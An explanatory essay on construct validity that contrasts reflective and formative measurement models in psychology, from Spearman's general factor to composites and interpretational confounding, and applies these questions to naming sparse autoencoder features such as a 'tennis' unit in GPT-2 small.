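# Reflective and formative measurement, construct validity, and when a network feature counts as a real concept

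## Constructs, indicators and network features

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the unobserved attribute that its users take it to measure. The term came from a committee of the American Psychological Association that worked from 1950 to 1954 on what test makers should investigate before publishing a test. Psychologists cannot observe a trait such as anxiety directly, so they infer it from answers, marks and ratings. Researchers who study the insides of neural networks now make similar inferences. In both fields, a statistical method produces a variable and researchers name it, which raises the question of whether the name refers to anything.

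### A factor named intelligence

The oldest well-known case is general intelligence. Charles Spearman (1904), in *General Intelligence*, compared pupils at a preparatory school on four subjects, on music, and on how finely they could tell two musical pitches apart. The comparison used correlations. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that expresses how closely two sets of scores go together. Take each pupil's distance x from the average on one measure and distance y on the other, and compute

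r = Σxy / √(Σx² · Σy²)

Pupils who are above average on both measures, or below average on both, add positive products to the top line and push r towards 1. If the two measures have nothing to do with each other, the products roughly cancel and r is near 0. Spearman's figures were these:

| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | |
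| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

The correlations are all positive, and they never rise down a column or along a row, except that mathematics correlates slightly more with music than with pitch. One would expect this pattern if all six abilities depended on a single factor, classics heavily and music less so. Spearman concluded from data of this kind that "there really exists a something that we may provisionally term" general intelligence.

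Spearman was more careful with the term "general intelligence" than many later researchers. He used it only as a label for the conditions of his experiment and left the question of what the measures had in common for separate investigation. He allowed that it might even be a group of functions. A correlation shows that two series have something in common, but the common element need not be a thing. For example, the wealth of two people will correlate if they hold shares in the same company.

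Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, defined a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test ...". The attribute may be all-or-nothing, like amnesia, or a matter of degree, like cheerfulness. An indicator is an observed variable, such as a mark in French or an answer on a questionnaire, from which a researcher tries to learn about a construct. Symptoms can also be indicators. *The Puzzling Unidimensionality of DSM-5 Substance Use Disorder Diagnoses* (2013) examines what it would mean for a list of diagnostic criteria to indicate one construct, such as dependence. Constructs belong to theories. Their counterparts in statistical models are latent variables, which are unobserved variables whose values the analyst has to infer from the observed ones.

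Factor analysis, a family of methods that grew out of Spearman's work, looks for a few latent variables, called factors, that would account for the correlations among observed variables. It splits each observed variable into a part shared with the others through the factors and a part peculiar to itself. A person's factor score is an estimate of where they stand on a factor. Principal component analysis (PCA) starts from the same data but assumes no latent variables. It computes a weighted sum of the observed scores, choosing weights of a fixed overall size that spread people out as widely as possible, and then computes further sums that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones. Components can be calculated exactly from the observed scores. When tests correlate strongly, the two methods often rank people in almost the same order, so a reader cannot tell from the numbers alone whether an author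 is positing a latent variable or only summarizing the scores.

According to *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (2017), psychologists routinely build a test, fit a model with common factors and conclude that differences in scores are due to underlying variables. Cronbach and Meehl thought that people who regard factors as "real dimensions" take on a substantial burden of proof. They also allowed a more modest reading, in which factors are a convenient frame of reference for describing behaviour.

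They also showed that the correlations behind a factor do not settle what it should be called. Their imaginary investigator sets out to test intelligence with seven subtests. Four of them (vocabulary, arithmetic, general information and similarities) correlate and yield one large factor, while reaction time and the other two drop out. The investigator decides that intelligence is the manipulation of words. This fits the finding that people who score low express themselves badly and misread complicated directions. Then a test of arranging blocks, with instructions given in pantomime, is found to depend heavily on the same factor. The verbal interpretation now looks wrong, although the original correlations have not changed.

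### A unit named tennis

The neural-network case comes from GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. At each token, every layer of GPT-2 small computes an activation, which is a list of 768 numbers called coordinates.

Single coordinates are hard to interpret. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, note that a language model's neurons tend to encode many concepts at once. Researchers often address this problem with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate model trained on the network's activations. Its encoder scores an activation on a large set of learned units, and nearly all the scores are zero. Its decoder gives each unit a direction, here a fixed list of 768 numbers, and rebuilds the activation by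 adding up the directions in proportion to the scores. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and limits how many units may be active at once, on the idea that a large body of text touches on many concepts but any one passage touches on few. PCA usually compresses data into fewer numbers, whereas an SAE can have far more units than the activation has coordinates.

Joseph Bloom trained an SAE with 24,576 units on the activations that enter GPT-2 small's last layer. Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues such units, labels number 4588 "details related to tennis tournaments and players". The unit is active on 0.172% of tokens. The token it most strongly promotes as the network's next word is "Tennis", followed by "tennis", "ATP" (the men's professional tour) and fragments such as "bledon", "Wim", "Dj", "Nad" and "Sere", which appear to come from Wimbledon, Djokovic, Nadal and Serena. Neuronpedia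 lists "tennis", "WTA" and "Djokovic" for a similar unit from Google's model Gemma 2 2B.

Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, wrote the label for the GPT-2 unit. There are too many units for people to label by hand. In the basic procedure Peng, Movva and colleagues describe, a researcher gives a language model some texts on which the unit scores high and some on which it scores low, and asks what the high-scoring texts share. A language model can then mark whether new texts contain the proposed concept, and the researcher checks how well these marks agree with the unit's scores.

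Automatic labels for units can be plainly wrong. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) searched an SAE with about 131,000 units for the single unit that best sorted the examples in each of many labelled datasets. The best unit for a dataset about Italy had an AUC of 0.989, meaning that a random Italian example outscored a random non-Italian one about 99 times in 100, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Other units' success looked like an accident of the data. For example, the best unit for spotting headlines from the Obama years, with an AUC of 0.782, was active on strings of numbers.

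Sometimes the researcher starts with a concept and uses a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a labelled concept from activations. For example, one can collect texts, mark each as being about tennis or not, and fit weights that turn an activation into a single score. Klein (2026) points out in *Decodability Is Not Validity* that the usual evidence that the score measures the concept is its ability to predict the labels of texts kept out of training. With an SAE, the researcher finds the variable first and names it afterwards, as Spearman did.

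People use "feature" loosely for what both methods produce. Here it means a direction or learned unit in a network's activations that somebody proposes as standing for something. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) call the learned unit a "latent" and keep "feature" for the property of the network that the unit may capture. The distinction matters because there are several tests for whether two units from different SAEs are the same, and the tests can disagree. The units might count as the same because their directions match, because they are active on the same inputs, or because removing them changes the output in the same way. Suvorikova and colleagues proved that two units can have identical directions and never be active together, and that two units can have perfectly correlated activations while their directions are at right angles.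 Anyone who speaks of "the tennis feature" has therefore chosen one of these tests or assumed that they all agree.

### Inputs as test-takers

Spearman had a table with a row for each pupil and a column for each measure. Someone who trains an SAE has a similar table, with a row for each input and a column for each coordinate of the activation. In both cases, a method uses the table to compute a new score for every row.

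| Psychological testing | Neural network | The tennis case |
|---|---|---|
| Test-taker | Input | A token, together with the text before it |
| Result on one test item | One coordinate of the activation | One of 768 numbers |
| Factor score | Feature score | How active unit 4588 is at that token |
| Whoever names the factor | Whoever labels the feature | GPT-3.5-turbo |

The input texts therefore correspond to test-takers, and the network's coordinates correspond to the questions. In the more familiar comparison between AI and mental testing, the model is the test-taker, as it is on a benchmark.

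*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives a good example of such an exam-taker, the headline "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title". The theory treats an activation as a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by a score for how strongly some concept is present in the input. The headline should score on discussing tennis, mentioning Djokovic, mentioning Nadal, and describing a championship match, an event in England and a decisive victory. These scores make up a profile of the headline, much as factor scores make up a profile of a pupil.

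The comparison is loose in two ways. An examiner writes a French paper to test French, and the mark means something before anyone runs an analysis, but no one designed the 312th coordinate of an activation to test anything. The proportions also differ. Spearman drew one general factor from six measures, whereas the SAE on GPT-2 small has 32 units for every coordinate. The analogy still works for asking what a score measures, but both differences make it harder to settle what a feature is by looking at the coordinates one by one.

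### Measuring a text and describing a network

Suppose that unit 4588 in GPT-2 is active on texts about tennis and on hardly anything else. We might conclude that the unit's score measures whether a text is about tennis, or that GPT-2 has the concept of tennis. People easily move from the first conclusion to the second, but that step needs an argument.

A short script that counts the words "tennis", "Wimbledon" and "backhand" would give a fair measure of whether a text is about tennis, but nobody would say the script has a concept of tennis. A score computed from a network's own activations may not show that the network has the concept either, although it seems to reveal what the network is thinking. Activations carry a good deal of information about the text, and some of it may play no part in what the network goes on to do. A probe's score is weaker evidence still, because the researcher's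 labels supply the concept and the probe's weights are not part of the network. An SAE is also a separate model, trained afterwards. Klein explicitly separates measuring a text from describing the network's computation, saying that the measures in *Decodability Is Not Validity* concern "what a score tracks in text, not what the model computes with it".

Psychologists rarely need to distinguish the thing that has the measured attribute from the thing whose mind is under discussion. A pupil who takes Spearman's tests, for example, is both. With a neural network, they are different objects. Being about tennis is an attribute of the headline, while the network corresponds to the battery of tests, so saying that the network has the concept of tennis is a claim about the battery.

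In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) argues that a representation stands for something, as the symbol "2" stands for the number two. AI researchers often call any internal pattern of activity a representation, but a pattern does not automatically meet this standard. Chalmers gives the name conceptual interpretability to finding out which concepts a system uses, and the important word is "uses". The standard for representation may be low, since Chalmers finds it plausible that even a thermostat represents the temperature. Meeting it would not show that the network believes anything about tennis. The list of words that unit 4588 promotes is relevant to use, because it concerns the network's output and not only the text. Still, making "Wimbledon" a more likely next word is a small part of what people ordinarily mean by having the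 concept of tennis.

### Three questions about a named variable

Measurement theorists have several ways to examine a variable like Spearman's general intelligence. Some concern whether the variable causes its indicators or is computed from them. General intelligence might make pupils do well in both French and classics, or "general intelligence" might be a name for a sum of their marks. Psychologists call the first kind of model reflective and the second formative. The same question applies to a network feature, because an encoder computes the feature's score from the activation, while the feature is supposed to help explain why the activation is as it is.

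Cronbach and Meehl held that making clear what something is means stating the laws in which it occurs. On this view, a researcher who wants to know what a factor or a feature is has to find out what it is correlated with, what it predicts and what it is independent of.

The Dutch psychologist Denny Borsboom asked more bluntly whether the attribute exists and whether it causes the scores. For the unit in GPT-2 small, the questions are whether being about tennis is a real property of texts, and whether differences between texts in that property cause the differences in the unit's activity.

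## Reflective measurement: the construct causes its indicators

The reflective model, in which the construct causes its indicators, is the standard model of measurement in psychology. For a single construct, it has one equation for each indicator:

x_i = λ_i ξ + δ_i

Here x_i is a person's score on indicator i, such as the French paper. The Greek letter ξ (xi) stands for the person's position on the construct, which nobody observes. The loading λ_i (lambda), a fixed number for each indicator, is how much the score changes when ξ rises by one unit. The term δ_i (delta) covers everything else that affects the score, such as a lucky guess, a gift for French in particular or a marker in a bad mood.

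If the scores and ξ are rescaled so that each has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 across people, the loading is the correlation between the indicator and the construct. (Variance is the average squared distance from the average.) The square of the loading is the share of the indicator's variance that the construct accounts for. With a loading of 0.8, the construct accounts for 64% of the variance and δ accounts for the other 36%.

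Rescaling loses no generality. The model also assumes that the δ terms are uncorrelated with ξ and with one another, and either assumption could be wrong. Under the second assumption, a pupil's luck or special gift in French does not help predict the same pupil's luck or special gift in classics.

### What the equation predicts

Take any two indicators, i and j. After rescaling, their correlation is simply the average across people of the product of the two scores. Multiplying out the two equations gives

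x_i x_j = λ_i λ_j ξ² + λ_i ξ δ_j + λ_j ξ δ_i + δ_i δ_j

The average of ξ² is 1, because that is its variance. The last three terms average zero under the two assumptions. This leaves

r_ij = λ_i λ_j

So two indicators correlate only through the construct. Among people with the same ξ, only the δ terms differ, and the correlation disappears. Psychometricians call this local independence. Researchers can't check it directly because they can't observe ξ, but it has observable consequences. Holding the other indicators fixed is an imperfect way of holding ξ fixed, so it should weaken the correlation without removing it. Van Bork, Grasman and Waldorp (2016) proved this for normally distributed scores in *Unidimensional factor models imply weaker partial correlations than zero-order correlations*.

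The equation also makes the indicators interchangeable samples of the construct's effects. Some have higher loadings than others, but they all carry information about the same ξ. An examiner could replace the French paper with a Latin paper that loads on the same construct, and the examination would still measure that construct, perhaps with more or less error.

### Four tests and their tetrads

Suppose four tests have loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. Multiplying the loadings in pairs gives six correlations:

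| | Test 1 (0.8) | Test 2 (0.7) | Test 3 (0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test 2 (0.7) | 0.56 | | |
| Test 3 (0.6) | 0.48 | 0.42 | |
| Test 4 (0.5) | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

There are three ways to split four tests into two pairs. For each split, multiply the two correlations:

- tests 1 and 2, tests 3 and 4: 0.56 × 0.30 = 0.168
- tests 1 and 3, tests 2 and 4: 0.48 × 0.35 = 0.168
- tests 1 and 4, tests 2 and 3: 0.40 × 0.42 = 0.168

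The products are equal because each contains all four loadings once, and 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.168. The difference between two such products is called a tetrad difference, and under the model every tetrad difference is zero. The same numbers illustrate the result of van Bork and colleagues, since the correlation between tests 1 and 2 falls from 0.56 to about 0.40 when tests 3 and 4 are held fixed.

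Data can break this pattern. Suppose tests 1 and 2 both involve long reading passages, and reading speed raises their correlation from 0.56 to 0.70. The first product becomes 0.21 while the others stay at 0.168, and no four loadings can reproduce that. The check needs at least four indicators. With three, there are three correlations and three loadings, so some set of loadings usually matches the correlations.

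Four of the school subjects in Spearman's table come fairly close. For classics, French, English and mathematics, the three products are 0.53, 0.52 and 0.47. The model describes the true correlations in a population, so a sample will deviate slightly even if the model is right, and statisticians have had tests for judging such deviations since 1928. According to the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2016), in *Factor Models*, larger batteries of mental tests departed from the tetrad equations by more than sampling error could explain. Spearman's followers, and then more systematically Thurstone, added factors to the model. That restored the fit, but every added factor makes the model harder to refute, and with as many factors as tests it can match any correlations.

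A failed tetrad does not rule out a common cause either, because the test also assumes linear relations. Ying, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A generalized tetrad constraint for testing conditional independence given a latent variable*, give an example in which one latent variable is the only source of correlation among four indicators. The classical tetrads still fail, because two of the indicators depend partly on the square of that variable. They devised a version of the test that allows for such nonlinear relations and applied it to four tests of spatial ability, where the data were consistent with a single factor.

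### Why a good fit does not prove a common cause

Shalizi calls it "logically fallacious" to infer a general factor from Spearman's correlations. Spearman's model implies vanishing tetrads, but so do other models, and several quite different ones would produce exactly the six correlations in the table above.

One of them has two constructs. Silva, Scheines and colleagues (2012) note in *Learning Measurement Models for Unobserved Variables* that if three indicators share one latent cause and a fourth has a different one, all three tetrads still vanish, no matter how the two causes are related. If test 4 loads 0.625 on a second ability that correlates 0.8 with the first, its correlation with test 1 is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.40, as before, and its correlations with tests 2 and 3 are also unchanged.

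The construct could divide people into types instead of varying by degree. The derivation used only the average and variance of ξ, so there could be two types of people, half with ξ = 1 and half with ξ = −1. More generally, any model with k continuous factors has a counterpart with k + 1 types that implies the same correlations. For example, six types could explain the correlations between personality measures as well as five factors do. The full distribution of scores may distinguish the two models if the types are far enough apart.

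Godfrey Thomson, a contemporary and critic of Spearman, proposed a model without any general ability. It has many small, independent abilities, say 10,000. Each test draws on a random selection of them, and a person's score is the sum of the abilities drawn on. If the four tests use 64%, 49%, 36% and 25% of the pool, tests 1 and 2 use 6,400 and 4,900 abilities and share about 3,136 by chance. Their correlation is the shared number divided by the square root of the product of the two totals, which is 3,136 / 5,600, or 0.56. The model also reproduces the other five correlations. *Measuring mental capacity* (2013) compared the two models and found them statistically indistinguishable, although they give radically different accounts of how the brain works.

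The indicators might also affect each other, as when poor sleep causes loss of energy, which lowers self-esteem. Kruis and Maris (2016), in *Three representations of the Ising model*, proved that for yes-or-no variables, a model in which the indicators affect each other can be mathematically equivalent to one in which they share a common cause.

A model can fit even when there is nothing to measure. Robert Wood showed in 1978 that if people toss coins and heads count as correct answers, the Rasch model fits the results perfectly. This model is a relative of the factor model for right-or-wrong items, in which the chance of success depends on the person's ability and the item's difficulty. It fits the coin tosses because everybody has the same "ability", although tossing coins involves no ability.

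Further evidence has to come from outside the set of indicators. If the construct ξ causes the indicators, anything else that affects them must do so through ξ. A training course that raises ξ by half a unit should raise the four tests by 0.40, 0.35, 0.30 and 0.25, in proportion to their loadings. A course that raised test 1 but not test 2 would count against the construct, even if the tetrads had vanished. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt (2022), in *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation*, showed that the indicators must also differ in the same proportions across the values of any outside variable, including a later outcome such as death.

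VanderWeele and Vansteelandt tried this on the Satisfaction with Life Scale, five statements that people rate from 1 to 7. The scale does well in factor analysis, where one factor seems to explain much of the variation. For four of the statements, earlier work had found that satisfied people were less likely to die over the next four years, with risk ratios between 0.72 and 0.85. For the fifth, "If I could live my life over, I would change almost nothing", the ratio was 0.98, practically no difference. They tested the proportions on 12,135 people and rejected the single causal factor, with a p-value of about one in 90 billion. The scale may still be a useful summary of several aspects of satisfaction, but the fit of one factor had not shown that one thing called life satisfaction affects survival.

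### Does the model need the construct to exist?

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003) argued in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* that it is inconsistent to keep a reflective model without claiming that its construct exists, even if the model's fit cannot establish that it does.

Their argument starts from two things that people call the latent variable. One is the symbol ξ in the equations. The other is a pupil's factor score, usually a weighted sum of the pupil's marks. Psychologists treat this score as an estimate of something about the pupil, such as intelligence, not of the symbol itself. So a user of the model has to say what that something is. A realist answers that it is an attribute that exists whether or not anyone measures it.

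Operationalists answer that there is nothing beyond the sum of the answers. Borsboom's dissertation, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, gives the example of "intelligence", which would mean whatever operations lead to a score on the Stanford-Binet intelligence test. But a sum of answers cannot cause those answers, as a reflective construct must. Different operations would also define different concepts. A test made of items a and b would measure one variable and a test made of b and c another, so nobody could state the hypothesis that all three items measure the same thing. Adaptive testing, in which a computer gives people different questions and places everyone on one scale, would make no sense.

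A milder position treats the model as a tool for compressing data or making predictions. Borsboom and colleagues don't object to compression, but they point out that it gives no reason to take the weights from latent variable theory. Other weights might work just as well, and principal components analysis seems better suited.

Constructivists regard the latent variable as a fiction, possibly a very useful one. Borsboom and colleagues object that the model allows for mistakes about the latent variable, which would be impossible if it had no true values. If John's weighted sum is higher than Jane's, for example, the theory allows that Jane is still the more intelligent, and can even give the probability of such a mistake. Similarly, an estimate of a loading can be wrong only if the loading has a true value. Switching to Bayesian statistics does not avoid the objection, because a Bayesian who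 spreads 100% of their belief over the possible values of a loading is certain that it has one of them.

A constructivist can reply that a "true" model is only one that fits all the observable data perfectly. Equivalent models, such as the one-construct and two-construct models of the four tests, would then be true together. A researcher who assumes the two-construct model and asks how strongly the constructs correlate would therefore also be assuming that there is only one construct. Borsboom and colleagues admit that this need not worry someone who never believed in either construct, and that a constructivist may yet find a way to make sense of the procedures.

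The argument from error seems weaker to the extent that error can be explained without a hidden attribute. John's "true" score could be his average over a thousand similar questions, and his score on twenty questions could easily differ from it. But an average of answers cannot cause the answers, as the reflective model requires of the construct. The best support for realism is therefore the direction of causation. Borsboom and colleagues contrast dominance, which they suppose leads people to agree that they would make good military leaders, with socioeconomic status, which changes because a person gets a raise. In the second case the indicators cause the construct, and the model does not require the construct to exist apart from them.

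Anyone who uses a reflective model and takes it literally assumes that the attribute exists, much as people who use ordinary statistical tests assume random sampling. Borsboom and colleagues say that a well-fitting model of IQ scores does not require anyone to believe in general intelligence, and they suspect that few latent variables in psychology would satisfy a demanding realist. Borsboom later defined a test as valid if the attribute it is meant to measure exists and causes the test scores.

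### Differences between people and causes within a person

Borsboom and colleagues argue that even if the realist is right and differences in intelligence cause differences in test scores, the model does not support the conclusion that Einstein's intelligence caused his answers.

The claim that people at John's level have a 0.70 probability of getting an item right could mean that John himself has a 70% chance, as if he tossed a weighted coin. Or it could mean that 70% of the people at his level always get the item right and 30% always get it wrong. Both give the same results when many people take the test once. To tell them apart, one would have to give John the same item many times and wipe his memory in between.

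Causation also requires something to vary. In the usual model each person has a single, constant value of ξ, and a constant cannot covary with anything. Borsboom and colleagues think that the statement "Einstein would have scored lower if he had been less intelligent" actually compares different people, because it means that the score would have been lower if the psychologist had tested someone less intelligent. By contrast, platform shoes would make Einstein himself taller, and he would then reach the same shelves as a person who was that tall to begin with. Nobody has shown that a person whose intelligence changed would likewise score the same as someone who had that level of intelligence to begin with.

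They describe how Einstein might continue the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. He reads the numbers, holds them in working memory, tries some rules, notices that each number is the sum of the two before it, and writes 13. General intelligence is not one of these steps. It accounts for differences between people, and two people at the same level may fail the same item for different reasons, one because he cannot remember the pattern and the other because he cannot mentally rotate shapes.

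Peter Molenaar and colleagues showed in simulations that the pattern of differences between people need not hold within each person. They gave each simulated person a separate factor structure, with one factor for some and two or more for others. A model with one or two factors still fitted the differences between people very well, even when most of the individuals had some other structure.

Real people seem to show a gap of this kind too. *Ergodic Subspace Analysis* uses data from 101 adults aged 20 to 31 who did the same set of cognitive tasks on about 100 days each. With that many days, researchers can compare correlations within one person over time with correlations across people. *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures* reports such a comparison for healthy young adults. The general factor was weaker within people than between them.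 Doing unusually well on one task on a given day did not predict how someone would do on other tasks that day unless the researchers already knew that person's own pattern.

Borsboom and colleagues expected constructs to vary in this respect. For arousal or mood, a person may differ from day to day in the same way that people differ from each other, so the same latent variable could explain both. For others, such as psychological distress, they thought one person's changes might follow a single dimension and another person's might follow several. A perfectly stable trait would explain differences between people but not how any one person changes. They found it "slightly embarrassing for psychology" that nobody could say with enough certainty which of these descriptions fits intelligence, attitudes or personality traits.

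## Formative measurement: the construct is made from its indicators

Socioeconomic status differs from a trait like dominance in that its indicators cause it. A reflective model of status would therefore have its arrows pointing the wrong way, and the formative model turns them round:

η = Σ γ_i x_i + ζ

The variable η (eta) is a person's position on the construct, here socioeconomic status. The indicators x_i are the person's income, years of education and occupational prestige. The weight γ_i (gamma) is how much η changes when indicator i rises by one unit and the other indicators stay the same. The error term ζ (zeta) covers everything else that affects status, such as family connections. It is the only error term and belongs to the construct, whereas in the reflective model each indicator has its own.

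### What changes when the arrows turn round

In the reflective model, indicators correlate because they share a cause. The formative equation does not imply that they correlate. Income and education are correlated in most countries, but they would contribute to status just as well if they weren't.

Bollen and Bauldry (2011), in *Three Cs in Measurement Models*, give an example from 483 Americans who answered questions about their health in 1991. Three of the questions were whether the person had been ill enough to see a doctor in the past year, had been in hospital or disabled in that year, and had been in hospital or disabled in the four years before it. Seeing a doctor correlated 0.34 with the recent hospital stay and 0.01 with the earlier one, and the two hospital questions correlated −0.23. Test makers usually check a set of items with Cronbach's alpha, an index of internal consistency.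 For n standardized items with an average correlation of r, it is

α = n r / (1 + (n − 1) r)

The correlations between the three questions average 0.04, so alpha is about 0.12. Test makers often look for an alpha of at least 0.7 and would drop these questions. Yet each event is a plausible reason for people to think their health is poor.

Edwards (2011), in *The Fallacy of Formative Measurement*, thinks researchers should abandon formative models, but he agrees that they cannot use internal consistency to tell formative models from reflective ones. A low alpha may only mean that reflective items are badly written, and formative indicators may happen to correlate highly.

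Dropping a formative indicator also changes the construct, whereas reflective indicators are interchangeable. If a sociologist drops occupational prestige from socioeconomic status, a poorly paid clergyman falls in the ranking, and the ranking now measures something else. Franke, Preacher and Rigdon (2008), in *Proportional structural effects of formative indicators*, quote Bollen and Lennox's 1991 rule that "omitting an indicator is omitting a part of the construct". Researchers who use formative indicators therefore try to include all the important ones.

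What the construct is about depends on the spread of its indicators as well as their weights. If two uncorrelated indicators both have a weight of 1, but one has a variance of 1 and the other a variance of 9, the second accounts for 90% of the variance in their sum. Similarly, in a country where nearly everybody leaves school at the same age, differences in status would be mostly differences in income, even with the same weights as elsewhere. Edwards counts this dependence on spread against formative models.

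Researchers can usually estimate reflective loadings from the correlations between the indicators alone, but they can't estimate formative weights this way. The formative equation doesn't constrain the correlations between the x_i, and nobody observes η, so any weights are compatible with the data. To estimate the weights, a researcher has to add variables that η affects. Most of the arguments about formative measurement arise from this requirement.

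### Causal indicators, composites and covariates

Bollen and Bauldry think much of the confusion comes from using "formative" for different things. They distinguish three kinds of variable that can appear on the right-hand side of the equation.

A causal indicator is a cause of the latent variable that also fits the definition of the concept. If perceived health is a person's overall view of their own well-being, then a stay in hospital is a causal indicator of it. The weight γ is the causal effect of the stay, so without it the person would have felt healthier by that amount. The model keeps an error term because other things affect perceived health too.

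A covariate is a variable that researchers include to avoid bias, although it is not part of the concept. For example, age may affect how healthy people feel, but it is not a measure of perceived health. Covariates enter the equation exactly as causal indicators do, so researchers can tell them apart only by the definition of the concept, not by any statistical result.

A composite is a weighted sum with no error term:

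C = Σ w_i x_i

Someone chooses the weights w_i, either in advance or to predict some outcome as well as possible, so they are not effects. The components need not have much in common. For example, a researcher who wants to compare the influence of education with that of demographic variables could add up age, sex and race. Whether to include education too would be a matter of convenience.

A composite score can be wrong only if its components or the arithmetic are wrong. In a decathlon, a faulty stopwatch can make the points wrong. Kruasom (2026), in *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research*, makes the general point that an exact sum of inaccurate numbers is still inaccurate. But if the times, distances and arithmetic are right, it makes no sense to ask whether the athlete's true decathlon score was different. A federation that adopted a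 new points table would change the competition without correcting any mistake about the athletes. *The Puzzling Unidimensionality of DSM-5 Substance Use Disorder Diagnoses* uses the phrase "measurement by fiat" for formative models generally, with professional accreditation as an example, but it fits composites best.

A researcher can still be wrong about how a composite relates to other variables. Suppose she forms two composites from two groups of variables and proposes that the groups are connected only through the composites. This proposal restricts the correlations between variables in different groups, so data can contradict it. *Confirmatory Composite Analysis* (2018) develops a test for such proposals. A failed test would be evidence against the proposed connections, but it would not show that the composites themselves were false.

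### A component mistaken for a cause

Principal component analysis produces composites. Suppose four personality scales have these correlations:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.6 | | |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | |
| D | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The first component is the weighted sum of the scales with the largest variance, given that the squared weights add up to 1. Here it gives every scale the same weight, 0.5. Its variance, called its eigenvalue, is the sum of any row of the full correlation table, 1 + 0.6 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.8. Four standardized scales have a total variance of 4, so the first component accounts for 1.8/4, or 45%, of the total. Each scale correlates 0.67 with it.

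A researcher could easily take this for a general trait with four respectable loadings. But if a single common cause had loadings of 0.67, every pair of scales would correlate 0.45, and no pair does. Other loadings don't help, because the tetrads fail:

- A with B, C with D: 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36
- A with C, B with D: 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01
- A with D, B with C: 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01

A model with two constructs would fit perfectly. One construct would affect A and B and the other C and D, with loadings of 0.77 and a correlation of 0.17 between the constructs.

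The component is still the best summary of the four scales in one number. A careful analyst would also look at the next component, which contrasts A and B with C and D and takes another 35%. Neither component is evidence of a cause, since PCA returns components for any table of correlations. (The same caution applies to the feature scores of an SAE.)

In *The Attack of the Psychometricians*, Borsboom (2006) accuses leading personality researchers of treating principal components as causes. A principal component analysis of many personality scales often returns five components, known as the Big Five, which include extraversion and neuroticism. In 2000, Robert McCrae and colleagues described the five as "biologically based psychological tendencies". Borsboom objects that components, like sums of answers, cannot cause the scores they are computed from, and that a causal claim needs at least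 a reflective model.

In 1996, McCrae and colleagues tested the five-factor model with confirmatory factor analysis, which checks whether a reflective model specified in advance reproduces the correlations. The model fitted badly, even for scales designed around the five components. McCrae and colleagues concluded that the method had "serious problems", but Borsboom thought the problem was in how psychologists interpret components.

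The misfit does not refute the five traits. Researchers usually specify these models so that each scale depends on only one trait, but a scale for assertiveness, say, could depend slightly on a second. Someone who believes in the traits can test a less strict model that allows this. That would be a defence of a reflective model, though, and the PCA would play no part in it.

### Does the meaning shift with the outcomes?

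Suppose a sociologist wants to estimate the weights for socioeconomic status and adds political knowledge as an outcome. Write the outcome as y = η + ε, where ε covers the other influences on it, and substitute the formative equation:

y = Σ γ_i x_i + (ζ + ε)

Suppose a sociologist runs an ordinary regression of political knowledge on income and education, and gets weights of 0.5 for education and 0.1 for income. Another sociologist uses home value as the outcome and gets 0.1 for education and 0.5 for income. Both report on "socioeconomic status", but the first sociologist's variable is mostly education and the second's is mostly income.

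David Heise noted in 1972 that the construct in a formative model is the composite of its indicators that best predicts the dependent variable, so its meaning depends on that variable as much as on the indicators. In 1976 Ronald Burt named this problem interpretational confounding, describing cases where the data give a latent variable a different meaning from the one the researcher assigned to it. Howell, Breivik and Wilcox, in *Reconsidering Formative Measurement* (2007), made it a main reason for preferring reflective measures when testing theories.

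Bollen (2007), in *Interpretational Confounding Is Due to Misspecification, Not to Type of Indicator*, answered that the cause is a misspecified model. If status affects political knowledge with strength β_1 and home values with strength β_2, then education affects the two outcomes by γ_1 β_1 and γ_1 β_2, and income affects them by γ_2 β_1 and γ_2 β_2. The ratio of education's effect to income's effect must then be γ_1/γ_2 for both outcomes. In the example, it is 5 for political knowledge and 1/5 for home values, so the effects cannot all pass through a single construct. Education presumably affects political knowledge independently of status, and a correct model would include that path. According to Bollen, confounding does not occur in a correctly specified model with either kind of indicator.

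In their reply, *Is Formative Measurement Really Measurement?* (2007), Howell and colleagues said that researchers usually cannot detect such misspecification. The sociologists in the example cannot detect it because each has one outcome, and a regression with one outcome fits whatever the weights turn out to be. The contradiction appears only if somebody puts both outcomes into the same model. Until then, different studies can use the same name for different constructs.

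Bainter and Bollen later tested the issue in a simulation, where the true model is known. The weights of the causal indicators were stable across correctly specified models. Rhemtulla, van Bork and Borsboom (2015), in *Calling Models With Causal Indicators "Measurement Models" Implies More Than They Can Deliver*, accept this result but object that the weights are stable only if the model contains outcomes that are independent of each other once η is fixed. This is the reflective model's assumption of local independence, so such outcomes are reflective indicators. They identify the latent variable on their own, and deleting the causal indicators would not change what η is.

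In their own example, the causal indicators of social interaction are time spent with friends, family, coworkers and online contacts, and the researcher wants to know whether social interaction affects friendship quality and well-being. To estimate the model, the researcher has to assume that these two outcomes have nothing in common except social interaction. If good friendships make people happy directly, the assumption is false, and η will represent whatever the two outcomes share.

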